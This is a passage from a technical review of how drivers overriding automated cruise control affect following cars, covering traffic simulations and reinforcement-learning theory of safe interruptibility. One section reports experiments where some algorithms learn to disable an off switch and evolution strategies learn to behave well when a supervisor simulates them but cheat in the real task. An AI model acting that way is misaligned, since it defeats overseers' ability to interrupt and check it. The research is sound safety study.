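| 30 m/s (vehicle ahead stationary) | 0.05 s | 2.75 s | 4.4 s |
| 25 m/s | 0.05 s | 3.7 s | 5.2 s |
| 20 m/s | 0.05 s | none | 7.9 s |
| 15 m/s | 0.05 s | none | none |

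The first driver's hard braking could trigger collision warnings in the cars behind, prompting their drivers to take over. No rule made drivers copy the car ahead, so the successive takeovers resulted from the motion of the cars. Because the later drivers were responding to warnings, their takeovers were not strictly overrides. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the second driver stayed on ACC but the third took over, so a disturbance can pass through a car without its driver intervening.

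Another test shows that a driver in a series of takeovers isn't necessarily reacting to an override ahead. A lead car slowed to a stop at about 1 m/s², and all three drivers behind it took over. The last driver did so more than 5 s before either of the others. The ACC cars had amplified the leader's braking, and the last driver met the largest disturbance.

The test most like an everyday override did not set off a chain of overrides. The driver of the second car took over, slowed gently to open a gap, and then changed lanes. Drivers widened their time gaps from 1.1 s to as much as 1.8 s, which at 30 m/s adds up to 21 m, slightly more than the 17 m in the earlier example. No run triggered a collision warning, whether one driver or several left the line. Lines of ten CACC cars had no warnings in this test, nor when they approached a slower vehicle or stopped gradually behind a leader.

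These results probably understate how often followers would take over, because the simulated drivers respond only to danger, not annoyance. Xiao and colleagues also limited the ACC lines to four cars because longer ones become unstable. Varotto and colleagues add that a model's traffic predictions could be unrealistic if it uses fixed rules for taking over and leaves out the changes in driving that follow. In the simulations, hard braking can lead several drivers to take over, but a gentle override does not necessarily affect the next driver's choice.

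### Many deactivations at a merge

Drivers may switch off automation more often where traffic joins a motorway, because they have to change lanes or make room. In *Unravelling effects of cooperative adaptive cruise control deactivation on traffic flow characteristics*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2018) used an extended version of the Delft model to simulate an 11 km, four-lane motorway with one on-ramp. They varied the share of cars with CACC from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, and the traffic on the ramp from 400 to 1,600 vehicles an hour. They ran each of the 24 combinations five times, simulating one hour of traffic in each run.

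Drivers in this simulation use CACC as much as they can. They switch it off to avoid a collision, to match speeds before a lane change, to let another car in, or to follow their route. After most deactivations, they can switch it back on within 2 to 10 s. When they take over, their desired time gap gradually rises from between 0.6 and 1.1 s under CACC to 1.4 s.

The table gives flows in vehicles per hour per lane. The last column gives the share of all vehicles near the merge that had CACC but were in manual mode, first at the highest flow before congestion and then during congestion.

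| Cars with CACC | Capacity without a ramp | Capacity at the merge | Flow out of the queue | CACC cars in manual mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,124 | 2,031 | 1,684 | none |
| 20% | 2,222 | 2,094 | 1,774 | 2.2%, then 6.4% |
| 40% | 2,353 | 2,197 | 1,837 | 5.7%, then 15.5% |
| 60% | 2,620 | 2,400 | 1,999 | 11.9%, then 23.4% |
| 80% | 3,092 | 2,708 | 2,268 | 7.8%, then 31.5% |
| 100% | 3,824 | 3,293 | 2,725 | 17.5%, then 42.2% |

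Capacity rose with each increase in the share of CACC cars, even with drivers switching the system off. But the capacity lost at the merge also grew, from 4% with no CACC cars to 14% with only CACC cars, compared with the road without a ramp. At low shares, most CACC cars ran on ordinary ACC because the vehicle ahead had no radio link.

Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the further fall in flow once a queue forms to CACC deactivation. Flow falls by 568 vehicles an hour per lane when every car has CACC and by 347 when all are driven manually, but the percentage falls are almost the same, at 17.2% and 17.1%. Manual traffic has no automation to switch off, so deactivation can't be the whole explanation. The study doesn't include a run in which drivers kept CACC on in the queue, which would have separated the effect of deactivation.

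The simulation shows deactivations spreading upstream. In a run with 60% CACC cars and 1,200 vehicles an hour on the ramp, speed at the merge fell after 28 minutes as deactivations there rose sharply. The slowdown and the deactivations then moved back along the road together. There were fewer than 50 deactivations per kilometre in five minutes at speeds above 80 km/h, mostly for lane changes. There were 100 to 200 at around 30 km/h, which Xiao and colleagues link to collision warnings in the waves of slow traffic. Slow traffic also packs more cars into each kilometre, so some of this increase would occur even if each driver were no more likely to take over.

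A driver who takes over leaves a longer gap, which reduces flow and can slow the cars behind. Slower, less even traffic then causes more collision warnings and more takeovers. The effect outlasts each takeover because a car needs time to close the gap after its driver switches CACC back on. Overrides could plausibly multiply through this feedback, but it works through congestion that many drivers create together, and the results do not link it to any single override.

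Takeovers can also reduce capacity even when one doesn't cause another. *Investigating Traffic Effects of Control Transitions in Level 3 Conditional Driving* (Alms and Wagner, 2026) simulated a German motorway where every level 3 car issued its own takeover request before a certain point. Capacity stayed close to normal when up to 10% of cars were automated, fell clearly at 20%, and fell further as the share rose. Spreading the requests out along the road recovered part of the loss.

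Alms and Wagner think lane changes partly explain why the losses at intermediate shares were larger than single-lane calculations had predicted. The automated cars stayed in lane while preparing to hand over, so most of the extra lane changes came from drivers around them. A driver behind an override may also change lanes instead of taking over from ACC or braking, which spares the cars behind but can disturb traffic in the next lane. Neither the model of Li and colleagues nor the Delft line of ACC cars includes such lane changes.

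## What does a learning car pick up from overrides in the car ahead?

The simulated drivers and controllers in the last section followed fixed rules, so an override ahead could slow them down but not change how they drove afterwards. A controller that learns from experience, however, may adapt badly to a driver ahead who often takes over and brakes. The argument for this concern is mathematical. Experiments in simulators and on small flying robots have tested parts of it, but none of them put a learning car behind a person who overrides.

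### How a program learns what an action is worth

Q-learning is a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The program keeps a table with one number for each action in each state. This number, the Q-value, estimates the total reward that will follow if the program takes the action now and the best available actions after that, with later rewards counting for less. After each step, the program updates the entry for the action it took:

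new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount γ sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose a car's Q-value for holding its speed is 10. The car holds its speed, earns a reward of 1 and reaches a state where the best action has a Q-value of 12. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new Q-value for holding speed is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 12), or 10.18. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but sometimes picks one at random so it keeps exploring.

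### Adam brakes, and Bob's car learns

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two hypothetical self-driving cars on an endless road too narrow for overtaking. Each car gets a reward for making fast progress and a penalty for getting too close to the vehicle in front. Without human overrides, both learn to drive fast with a large gap between them.

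Adam sits in the front car and often takes over to brake, which slows both cars. Bob, in the car behind, never touches the controls. When Bob's car is very close, Adam doesn't brake because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car therefore collects more reward by following too closely, even with the small penalty for doing so. When it snows, Adam wants to slow down but doesn't dare, because Bob's car is right behind him.

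The numbers in this example are invented because El Mhamdi and colleagues give none. Bob's car earns a reward of 1 per step at full speed and 0.4 when Adam's braking slows it. It loses 0.2 whenever it is too close to Adam's car.

| Bob's car | Adam never overrides | Adam brakes in half of all steps, unless Bob's car is close |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its distance | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Follows too closely | 0.8 | 0.8 |

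With these rewards, following closely gives Bob's car a net gain once Adam brakes in more than a third of steps. Drivers override far less often than that overall. In the German commuting study by Schwager and colleagues, they corrected the car-following about once every 17 km. But a driver who brakes at the same bend every morning has a high override rate in that state, and Q-learning keeps a separate value for each state. The designer of Bob's car can easily discourage close following with a penalty above 0.6, which makes it a net loss however often Adam brakes, or rule it out with a fixed minimum gap.

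The story also depends on Adam's fear, and there is little evidence that drivers who take over hold back from braking because of the car behind. In the simulator experiment by Liang and colleagues, drivers braked harder in denser traffic, but their lane was blocked and they had little choice.

Adam could also be malicious and brake to teach the cars behind him a dangerous habit. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that the same protection would work, since Bob's car has to avoid learning from the interruptions whatever Adam's motive. "Interruption" is the theory's term for a human replacing an agent's action, and an override is one example.

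### A single learner that ignores interruptions

The idea began with a single learner, the warehouse robot in Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so the expected reward for carrying a box falls to 0.5. The robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody meant to discourage it from going out.

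A learner is safely interruptible if, however people interrupt it during training, what it learns approaches the best behaviour for a world in which nobody will ever interrupt it again. Q-learning has this property, provided it explores enough. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, doesn't, because its update uses the action that actually comes next rather than the best action in the next state.

Suppose the car's Q-value for holding its speed is again 10, but in the next state its driver takes over and brakes, and braking there has a value of 6. Sarsa's new value for holding speed is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (1 + 5.4), or 9.64. The value falls because holding speed led to a state where the driver took over. Q-learning still uses 12, the highest action value in that state, and gets 10.18.

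Orseau and Armstrong use a world with two states to prove that interruptions can change what Sarsa learns. The agent can get a reward of 0.9 per step by staying in a state where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step by passing through a state where an interruption forces it to take an action with no reward. With γ = 0.5, the second option is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if they succeed at least half the time. Staying is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns to stay. A simple fix is for Sarsa to update using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the human imposed.

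Q-learning in Bob's car learns from Adam's overrides, even though Q-learning in Adam's car ignores them. The formula in Bob's car uses the best of that car's own next actions, but Adam's braking affects the reward and the next state, and the formula can't separate that effect from everything else that happens on the road.

The definition also fails when there are several learners, because it compares the learner with an optimal policy, and the best policy for one learner depends on what the others do. Since they are all changing at once, learning may never settle.

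### Two conditions for several learners

El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore do not require agents to learn the optimal policy. They require only that interruptions leave the learning process unchanged, which they call dynamic safe interruptibility. Under this definition, the agents must keep trying every combination of actions in every state, however long training lasts. Interruptions also must not change the probability of any particular update, given the agents' current Q-values, the state and the action.

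This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because overrides can still push the cars into some states more often than others. If learning could settle on more than one outcome, that imbalance may determine which one it reaches.

The exploration condition fits awkwardly with real cars, because the theory meets it partly by letting agents disobey. Both papers use a number θ for the chance that an agent obeys once someone has pressed the button. It starts below 1, so that interruptions can't block exploration, and rises towards 1 over time. One schedule that El Mhamdi and colleagues prove sufficient is

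θ = 1 − c / n^(1/m)

where n counts visits to the state, m is the number of agents and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1, two cars reach 90% obedience after 100 visits to a state. Ten cars need ten billion. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed the schedule for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and they expect that a faster one would do in practice.

But a car that meets UN Regulation No 171 can never ignore its driver. On a real road, exploration would have to come from drivers who leave the automation on often enough in every situation. If everyone takes over in snow, the car learns only about the actions people choose in snow.

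### Learners that see every action, and learners that don't

A joint action learner observes every agent's action and keeps a separate Q-value for each combination of actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such learners satisfy both conditions if they explore enough and their update rule is neutral. An update rule is neutral if, given the state, the joint action and the Q-values, neither the rule nor the data it uses depends on θ. Q-learning is neutral, but ordinary Sarsa is not.

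The proof works because an action has the same consequences whoever chose it. If Adam's car brakes at 2 m/s², the gap to Bob's car shrinks in the same way whether Adam or the controller applied the brakes. Interruptions change how often each combination of situation and action occurs but not what happens next, so each entry in the table still converges on the correct value.

The table soon becomes enormous, because ten cars with five possible actions each have about 9.8 million combinations in every state. Bob's car also controls only its own action, so it can't choose what to do from accurate values alone. Q-learning values the next state by the best combination available there, which in effect assumes that the car ahead will cooperate. A follower that assumes this could leave too little room for a driver who brakes. If it instead estimates how often the car ahead brakes, the interruptions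 affect its learning again through that estimate. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say the definition would have to cover every quantity that the choice of action depends on.

An independent learner records only the value of its own actions, which takes less computation and is closer to what a car can observe. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent Q-learners fail the second condition even in a very simple game, where two agents each choose 0 or 1 and both earn 1 if their choices match and nothing if they don't.

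Suppose the other agent picks 0 with probability 0.9. The learner then earns 0.9 on average by picking 0 and 0.1 by picking 1. If a human forces the other agent to pick 1 in half of all steps, it picks 0 in only 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of steps and 1 in the remaining 0.55.

| Learned value | No interruptions | Other agent forced to 1 half the time | Interrupted steps discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learner, own action 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
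| Independent learner, own action 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Joint action learner, actions match | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint action learner, actions differ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The independent learner switches to action 1, although nobody interrupted it and the other agent's own policy never changed. If the interruptions stop, it will play the wrong action until it relearns. In this game, the learner's preference flips only if the human intervenes in more than about 44% of steps. At 1%, the action values barely move, to 0.891 and 0.109. As with Adam, rare overrides do little harm unless they concentrate in particular states.

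### Discarding the interrupted steps

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose telling every agent, at the end of each step, whether any agent was interrupted, and excluding interrupted steps from the learning. Independent learners then satisfy both conditions. In the matching game, the other agent followed its own policy in all the remaining steps, so the values return to 0.9 and 0.1.

A simulator can easily signal to Bob's car when Adam overrides his controller. On a road, the brake lights look the same whether Adam or the controller is braking, so Adam's car would have to send the signal, perhaps by radio. If even one override is missed, a step that should have been removed stays in the data.

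The rule also throws away a lot of data, because an interruption anywhere in the system disqualifies the step for everyone. If each car independently has a 1% chance of interruption per step, the share of steps that survives is 0.99 raised to the number of cars:

| Cars in the system | Steps that survive |
|---|---|
| 2 | 98% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

Real overrides cluster at merges, exits and queues, so more steps would remain overall than the table suggests, but few would come from the places where followers most need experience. Bob's car could instead discard only the steps in which the car directly ahead was interrupted. The theorem doesn't cover that version, and the data would still include a slowdown that began with an override five cars ahead.

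The proof assumes that the number of states is finite and that every agent sees the complete state of the system. Even one pair of cars has about 168,000 states if a designer divides the gap into 100 steps of 1 m and each speed into 41 values from 0 to 40 m/s. Real controllers use neural networks, which estimate values for states they have never visited. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may fit too closely to the states that interruptions produce. They suggest training it more often on data recorded long after the last interruption, but did not test this.

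Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that discarding can itself create a bias unless the decision to interrupt depends only on the state. Suppose a human steps in whenever the other agent in the matching game picks 1. After filtering, that agent seems to always pick 0, and the learned values become 1 and 0 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. Driving may well resemble this case, since Wang and Zhou found that drivers tended to take over when the automation closed on the vehicle ahead faster than the drivers would have. Filtering would remove many of the automation's late reactions from the record, and Bob's car would learn that the car ahead never brakes late.

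Something similar happens when a driver sees something the sensors miss. If a car can't distinguish ice from water, and its driver takes over on ice, the only roads left in the data that look wet to the car are ones that were safe at full speed.

Filtering also removes useful practice. A follower needs to learn that the car ahead may brake without warning, and an override is a good example. The follower should not learn that following closely stops the driver ahead from braking. Both lessons come from the same steps, so the rule discards both. In mixed traffic, some practice would remain, because a car that a person always drives is never "interrupted" and its braking stays in the data. Cars that train only with other automated cars would lose every example of human braking.

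### When something else replaces the agent's action

Later research has mostly examined agents whose own actions are overridden. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the standard reinforcement learning model with a rule that determines which action actually happens, given the state and what the agent's policy would have chosen. The rule can represent a human override, a safety limit or a damaged actuator.

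One study tested four algorithms in two small simulated worlds. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updated with its own choice of next action | No | Yes |
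| Sarsa, updated with the action that really happened | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Each algorithm handles either interruptions or damage to its own controls correctly, but not both. Algorithms that ignore interruptions also ignore damage, because they treat both as a change of action. A learning car that ignored its driver's overrides in this way might also fail to learn that a manoeuvre overheats its brakes. Langlois and Everitt note that designers can sometimes avoid this by recording the damage as a change in the state of the world.

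Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward, so they exploit whatever raises the total. In a third test, a supervisor first simulated the agent's policy and stopped the real task if the simulated agent cheated. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the simulation and cheated in the real task. Q-learning cheated in both, and the supervisor stopped it every time, so it lost reward but its flaw was easy to see.

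In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) return to the case of several learners. They trained three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles while a central safety filter replaced any unsafe action with a nearby safe one. They then removed the filter and counted the runs with a collision. They also ran the trained policy on 16 robots at once, with two obstacles.

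| Training method | Collisions, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning only from the actions the robots carried out | 8.0% | 100% |
| Soft actor-critic, plus the filter's advice in invented near-collisions | 0% | 13% |
| Actions carried out, plus the same advice | 0% | 7% |
| The filter's advice only | 0% | 2% |

Soft actor-critic, which Zhong and colleagues used for their car-following controller, did badly because it attributed the safe result of the filter's correction to the unsafe action it had proposed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing, since many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action and get the same reward. Recording the action actually taken, as Langlois and Everitt's version of Q-learning does, removed most of the problem for three robots.

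It didn't help with 16 robots, because the filter had kept them out of near-collisions and the data contained almost none. Discarding interrupted steps could cause a similar problem, since people often override when a gap is shrinking, and those states would be missing from the data. Gadipudi and colleagues supplied the missing cases by generating artificial near-collisions and computing the filter's response to each. The result carried over to real hardware. In 17 of 18 flights with three or five small drones and no filter, every drone reached its goal without contact.

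A similar approach for cars would need a model of how the vehicle ahead brakes when its driver takes over. The law Wang and Zhou fitted could serve as that model for the first few seconds. The analogy is limited, though, because the filter corrected each robot's own mistakes by a consistent rule, whereas Adam overrides his own car, not Bob's, for reasons that Bob's car can't detect.

Ignoring interruptions makes sense only if they will stop after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead builds safety overrides into a simulated world with two competing robots, so that each robot learns from what actually happens. The robots receive no signal that an override occurred and no penalty for causing one. Drivers will keep overriding after a car's training ends, which favours this approach for Bob's car. But it leaves in place the incentive to follow Adam too closely, so the reward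 or a fixed minimum gap has to remove it.

### Learning from a car's own overrides

Carmakers usually want a car to learn from its own driver's overrides, since these can show where the automation went wrong. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) trains an agent to imitate what people do when they step in and to avoid the actions that made them step in. That is nearly the reverse of safe interruptibility, but the two aims can coexist in one car. Bob's car can learn from Bob's overrides, which are evidence about its own driving, without learning from Adam's, which are mostly evidence about Adam's car.

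Overrides by a car's own driver are still noisy evidence that the car made a mistake. Schwager and colleagues attributed more than half of interventions to preference, and a driver who reacts to a mistake may react late. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for both problems. They used 11,162 recordings of takeovers in production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, each covering the 30 s before and after the driver stepped in. The cars ran an end-to-end model, a single network that turns camera and lidar data into a planned path.

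Their method keeps the takeovers in the training data but changes some of the recorded paths that the model learns from. For each moment before a takeover, it generates alternatives to the recorded path. Some shift the driver's correction earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 s, and others vary the paths that the model had planned. A second network, trained on ordinary driving and on the takeovers, scores them all. The method replaces the recorded path only in the last 6 s before a takeover, and only if an alternative scores clearly higher.

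Ren and colleagues tested the retrained models in reconstructions of 587 difficult real scenes. They counted a run as a success if it passed automatic checks, including a check for collisions.

| Model | Success, all scenes | Success when another vehicle cut in |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 70.9% | 86.9% |
| Trained to copy the recordings | 75.3% | 84.9% |
| Trained on the edited recordings | 81.6% | 92.7% |

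Copying drivers directly helped overall but made the car slightly worse at handling cut-ins. The editing replaced about a third of the recorded paths before takeovers. In a separate comparison, a version that replaced a path whenever an alternative scored higher changed 78% of them and succeeded less often than the more selective version (79.4% against 81.4%). So it matters which paths are replaced, and much of what drivers did was worth keeping.

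These tests can't show whether a follower would brake or collide in response to the new behaviour, because the surrounding vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. In one scene with a pedestrian, the retrained model braked earlier and at up to 3.8 m/s², compared with 2.5 m/s² before retraining. The car avoided hitting the pedestrian as a result, but a follower using the ACC that Milanés and Shladover tested could not have braked as hard.

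Three other methods learn from overrides of the vehicle they are training. *DRARL* (2025) identifies which surrounding vehicles led to a disengagement, then simulates the situation so the controller can practise. *TakeAD* (2025) trains the model to imitate expert takeovers, then to prefer the expert's choices to its own. *DTCCL* (2025), for automated buses, treats each disengagement as a high-value example of how the human and the controller differ. When a human overrides the car ahead, however, that car's braking is recorded as ordinary traffic, with no label to mark the override.

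### Learning on the road or between updates

Bob's car learns continuously as it drives, but most automated cars don't appear to. Ren and colleagues retrain their model offline and propose sending it to cars as an over-the-air update. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo describes reinforcement learning as part of training. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company assesses safety-relevant software updates against twelve acceptance criteria before releasing them.

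With central updates, a car can't adapt to Adam during a journey. His habit would matter only if many drivers shared it and it left a pattern in the training data. Engineers could then notice the closer following before release, but if they missed it, every updated car would follow too closely.

Central training could also help with the missing signal. A company with recordings from both Adam's and Bob's cars could match them by time and place, then label Adam's override in Bob's data. It could then keep the step as practice at responding to sudden braking, rather than discard it. This wouldn't work for other makers' cars unless the companies shared their records.

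The type of simulation also affects what a controller can learn. In a replay like the one Ren and colleagues used, Adam brakes when he did in the recording, however close Bob's car gets, so a controller trained this way can't discover that closeness deters him. Waymo (2026) argues that replay is insufficient because the recorded traffic doesn't react to the car, and that reinforcement learning needs simulated traffic that does. That is a good argument, but if the simulated drivers brake less when someone follows closely, a controller with a weak penalty for closeness can learn to follow closely to keep them from braking.

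Some production cars learn on the road. *Based on driving style*, a page of Kia's owner's manual, describes a cruise control that continuously learns the driver's following distance, acceleration and reaction speed, but only while the driver is driving. Hyundai Motor Group, which announced the technology, says the system drives in the same pattern as the driver.

A system like this copies its driver instead of seeking reward, so it has no incentive to deter Adam from braking. It could still learn a bad habit from Bob. If he responds to Adam's braking by following more closely, the cruise control may learn that shorter distance and keep it behind other cars. If its training data includes the seconds just after Bob's own overrides, it will also learn partly from moments when he was braking hard or hurrying to close a gap, which may not be how he likes to drive the rest of the time.

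## Do trained controllers and human habits still work after the car ahead changes to manual driving?

An override can also leave a follower unprepared if it gets no information about the change. The follower may be a controller that engineers trained and then fixed, a controller that keeps estimating how its leader drives, or a person used to automated cars. All three rely on driving patterns from before the override. The closest experiments change the leader between drives rather than during one, so they provide only indirect evidence about overrides.

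### Controllers fixed before the override

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a controller's training data and those that occur in use. If a controller was trained behind automated cars that drive smoothly, its data includes many small corrections but very little hard braking, so training did little to correct its mistakes when the car ahead brakes hard. One mistake can also move it further from the training data, because braking too little can leave a shorter gap than any it was trained on.

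Suppose that leaders in training never braked harder than 1 m/s², and that the follower learned to match them after a 1 s delay and never to brake harder than 1.5 m/s². Both cars travel at 30 m/s, 33 m apart. If the leader slows to 18 m/s at 1 m/s², the gap shrinks by 12 m and the controller looks safe. If a driver takes over the leader and slows to the same speed at 3 m/s², the follower needs 36 m and has only 33 m. It hits the leader while closing at 3 m/s, unless emergency braking intervenes. Braking at 1.7 m/s² would have avoided the collision, but training never required the follower to brake that hard.

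Engineers can measure the size of a shift. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) examines how a learned traffic-signal controller gets worse as test traffic departs from its training traffic. Its measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probability p of each event in training with its probability q in the test:

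D = sum of q ln(q/p)

Applied to a car's leader, with invented numbers, it gives a total of 0.53:

| Leader's braking | Share in training (p) | Share after an override (q) | Contribution to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m/s² | 95% | 70% | −0.21 |
| 1 to 2 m/s² | 4.9% | 20% | 0.28 |
| Over 2 m/s² | 0.1% | 10% | 0.46 |

The event that was rarest in training contributes most to the measure. But the measure does not account for consequences, so a harmless event counts as much as an equally rare dangerous one.

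*Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) trained a policy that decides when automated cars should change lanes to form platoons. It then tested the policy after scaling the simulated human drivers' car-following and lane-changing settings by 5% and 10%, making them either more aggressive or calmer. It reports that the policy was robust and attributes this to the policy's use of the relative positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, which change little when all drivers shift together.

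An override is a harder test for the policy than the shifts in that study. In the earlier example, the time gap rose from 1.0 to 1.5 s, a 50% change, while the largest shift in the study was 10%. Also, only one car changes, partway through the drive, whereas the simulated drivers kept their shifted settings for a whole run. The explanation for the policy's robustness therefore doesn't apply to an override.

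A fixed controller, designed without machine learning, can have the same problem. In *Stabilizing traffic with autonomous vehicles*, Wu, Bayen and Mehta (2018) chose the gains of an automated car to suit one model of human driving. They calculated that one such car could steady up to 16 human-driven ones, the source of the 6% figure mentioned earlier. The controller also coped with small variations in the human model. But if traffic is at that limit, with ten automated cars and 160 human-driven ones, a single override leaves nine automated cars to steady 161 human-driven ones. That is nearly 18 each, which exceeds the limit of 16.

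### Predictions built from recordings

A predictive controller forecasts the next few seconds for different possible actions, carries out the first step of the best plan, and then forecasts again. Most versions need a model of how nearby drivers behave. *Data-Driven Predictive Control for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2021) introduces DeeP-LCC, a method that uses recorded trajectories instead of that model.

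The method relies on a property of linear systems. If a recording contains enough varied motion, any motion the system can produce is a weighted sum of pieces of that recording. The controller finds weights that reproduce the last few seconds of traffic, then applies them to what came next in each piece. This produces a forecast without an explicit model of how the drivers behave.

An override can make this forecast wrong in two ways. The recorded pieces come from traffic in which a controller drove the car, so there may be no mixture of them that matches how the person drives it. If DeeP-LCC controlled the overridden car, the method also loses an input, because it can no longer choose that car's acceleration. The design limits spacing to prevent collisions, but a controller can apply such limits only to the gap it forecasts, so a wrong forecast can leave the real gap unsafe even when the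 planned gap is safe.

New recordings would fix the mismatch between the controller's training data and the manually driven car ahead, but only after the person has driven long enough to supply them. Engineers could instead record both automated and manual driving in advance and have the controller switch between the two sets of recordings, if the car behind can detect which mode the car ahead is in.

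### Estimates that go out of date

A controller that estimates the behaviour of the car ahead while driving should handle a lasting change better, but its estimate will be wrong just after the change. The error lasts longer if the controller is slow to discount old data.

Suppose a follower measures its leader's preferred time gap ten times a second, with a random error of 0.3 s each time. The leader drives itself at a gap of 1.0 s for ten minutes, then a person who prefers 1.5 s takes over. The table compares a plain average of all the data with two averages that give older data steadily less weight. For simplicity, it assumes the measurements reflect the new preference immediately.

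| Memory | Estimate after 2 s | Estimate after 10 s | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything since the start | 1.00 s | 1.01 s | 0.004 s |
| About 20 s | 1.05 s | 1.20 s | 0.015 s |
| About 2 s | 1.32 s | 1.50 s | 0.048 s |

Faster forgetting makes the estimate noisier, and a noisy estimate can make the car make needless speed changes behind a steady leader. Even the 2 s memory is slow compared with an override, since half of the conflicts after a takeover in Wang and Zhou's recordings were over in about 2.1 s. Estimation can therefore help the follower adjust to the new driver, but the follower needs another way to handle the first braking.

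*Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* (2026) tested learning after a sudden change, though the change was to the car's own steering. After 10,000 steps, the researchers added a fixed offset to the steering angle, 0.2 radians in a simulated racing game and 0.1 radians on a real line-following vehicle. On the real vehicle, the reward fell and then returned to about its earlier level. The simulated results were more mixed:

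| Network | Reward before the shift | Just after it | After further learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LrcSSM | −363 | −391 | −88 |
| LRU | 181 | −290 | −116 |
| CT-RNN | −230 | −423 | 143 |

Two networks ended up better than they started, while the third recovered just over a third of its loss. Most of these averages have standard deviations in the hundreds, so they don't rank the networks reliably. For overrides, the time scale matters more than the ranking, because the experiment measured progress in laps and a driver who takes over may finish braking before a network like these has changed much.

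### A platoon that learns from one stored sample

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Longitudinal Platooning Design Based On Concurrent Learning*, deal with another unknown, the follower's own engine and brakes. A car doesn't reach the acceleration its controller commands at once. If c is the commanded acceleration, a the actual one and a′ its rate of change, their model is

τ a′ = c − a

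The powertrain time constant τ is the time a car takes to complete about 63% of a suddenly commanded change. If the follower's controller uses the correct τ and receives the leader's acceleration by radio, it can keep the leader's speed changes from disturbing the spacing. If it uses the wrong τ, the spacing error keeps oscillating as long as the leader's speed does.

In principle, one measurement is enough to find τ. If the car is at a steady speed, the controller commands −2 m/s², and the acceleration starts to change at −8 m/s³, then τ is 2/8, or 0.25 s. At constant speed with no new command, both sides of the equation are zero, so the data give no information about τ. Ordinary adaptive control therefore needs the leader to keep varying its speed. Concurrent learning keeps using past samples alongside new data. Wen and colleagues prove that one nonzero stored sample is enough for the estimate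 to converge on the true value.

Wen and colleagues simulated a leader and four followers with a time gap of 0.72 s. The cars started at 8 to 12 m/s, and the followers' true time constants ranged from 0.05 to 0.3 s. The leader's command was a mixture of two sine waves in one set of runs and zero in the other. When the command varied, both the ordinary adaptive controller and the new one found the true time constants, and the new one was faster. When the command was zero, only the new one found them. Wen and colleagues put the new controller's estimation error at 4%, against 11% for the ordinary one.

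In the simulation, the leader's command follows the same formula throughout each run and every follower keeps the same controller, so no run includes an abrupt change of driver.

The proof covers any leader whose commands stay within some limit, as a person's braking does. It would therefore apply whoever was driving, provided that the leader's car kept transmitting its acceleration. The estimate of τ would also remain valid, because τ describes the follower's own machinery, which an override ahead doesn't alter. But the model has no braking limit, so it can't show whether a real car could brake hard enough.

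If the same method estimated the leader's driving style, a stored sample from the automated period would keep biasing the estimate towards a controller that was no longer driving. Wen and colleagues cite versions of concurrent learning for systems that switch or change over time, and leave switching between CACC and ACC to future work.

### Safety limits and fallback controllers

A follower can also protect itself without predicting its leader at all. One way is a safety filter like the one the robots in the last section trained with, but applied to the gap. Using v for the follower's speed, u for the leader's and g for the gap, suppose the gap must never fall below 0.8 s of travel. The margin m is then g − 0.8v. If the filter lets the margin shrink by no more than half its size per second, the acceleration a must satisfy

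a ≤ (u − v + 0.5m) / 0.8

For a follower travelling at 30 m/s with a gap of 30 m, the margin is 6 m. If the leader is travelling at 27 m/s, the follower may hold its speed but not accelerate. If the leader is travelling at 25 m/s, the follower must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. The rule uses only the gap and the two speeds, so it works the same way whether a person or a controller is driving the car ahead.

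The formula still depends on how hard the car can brake. With no margin left and a closing speed of 5 m/s, it requires braking at 6.25 m/s², more than twice what the ACC in Milanés and Shladover's test cars could deliver. A designer can allow for this by setting a larger minimum gap, but that takes up more road space.

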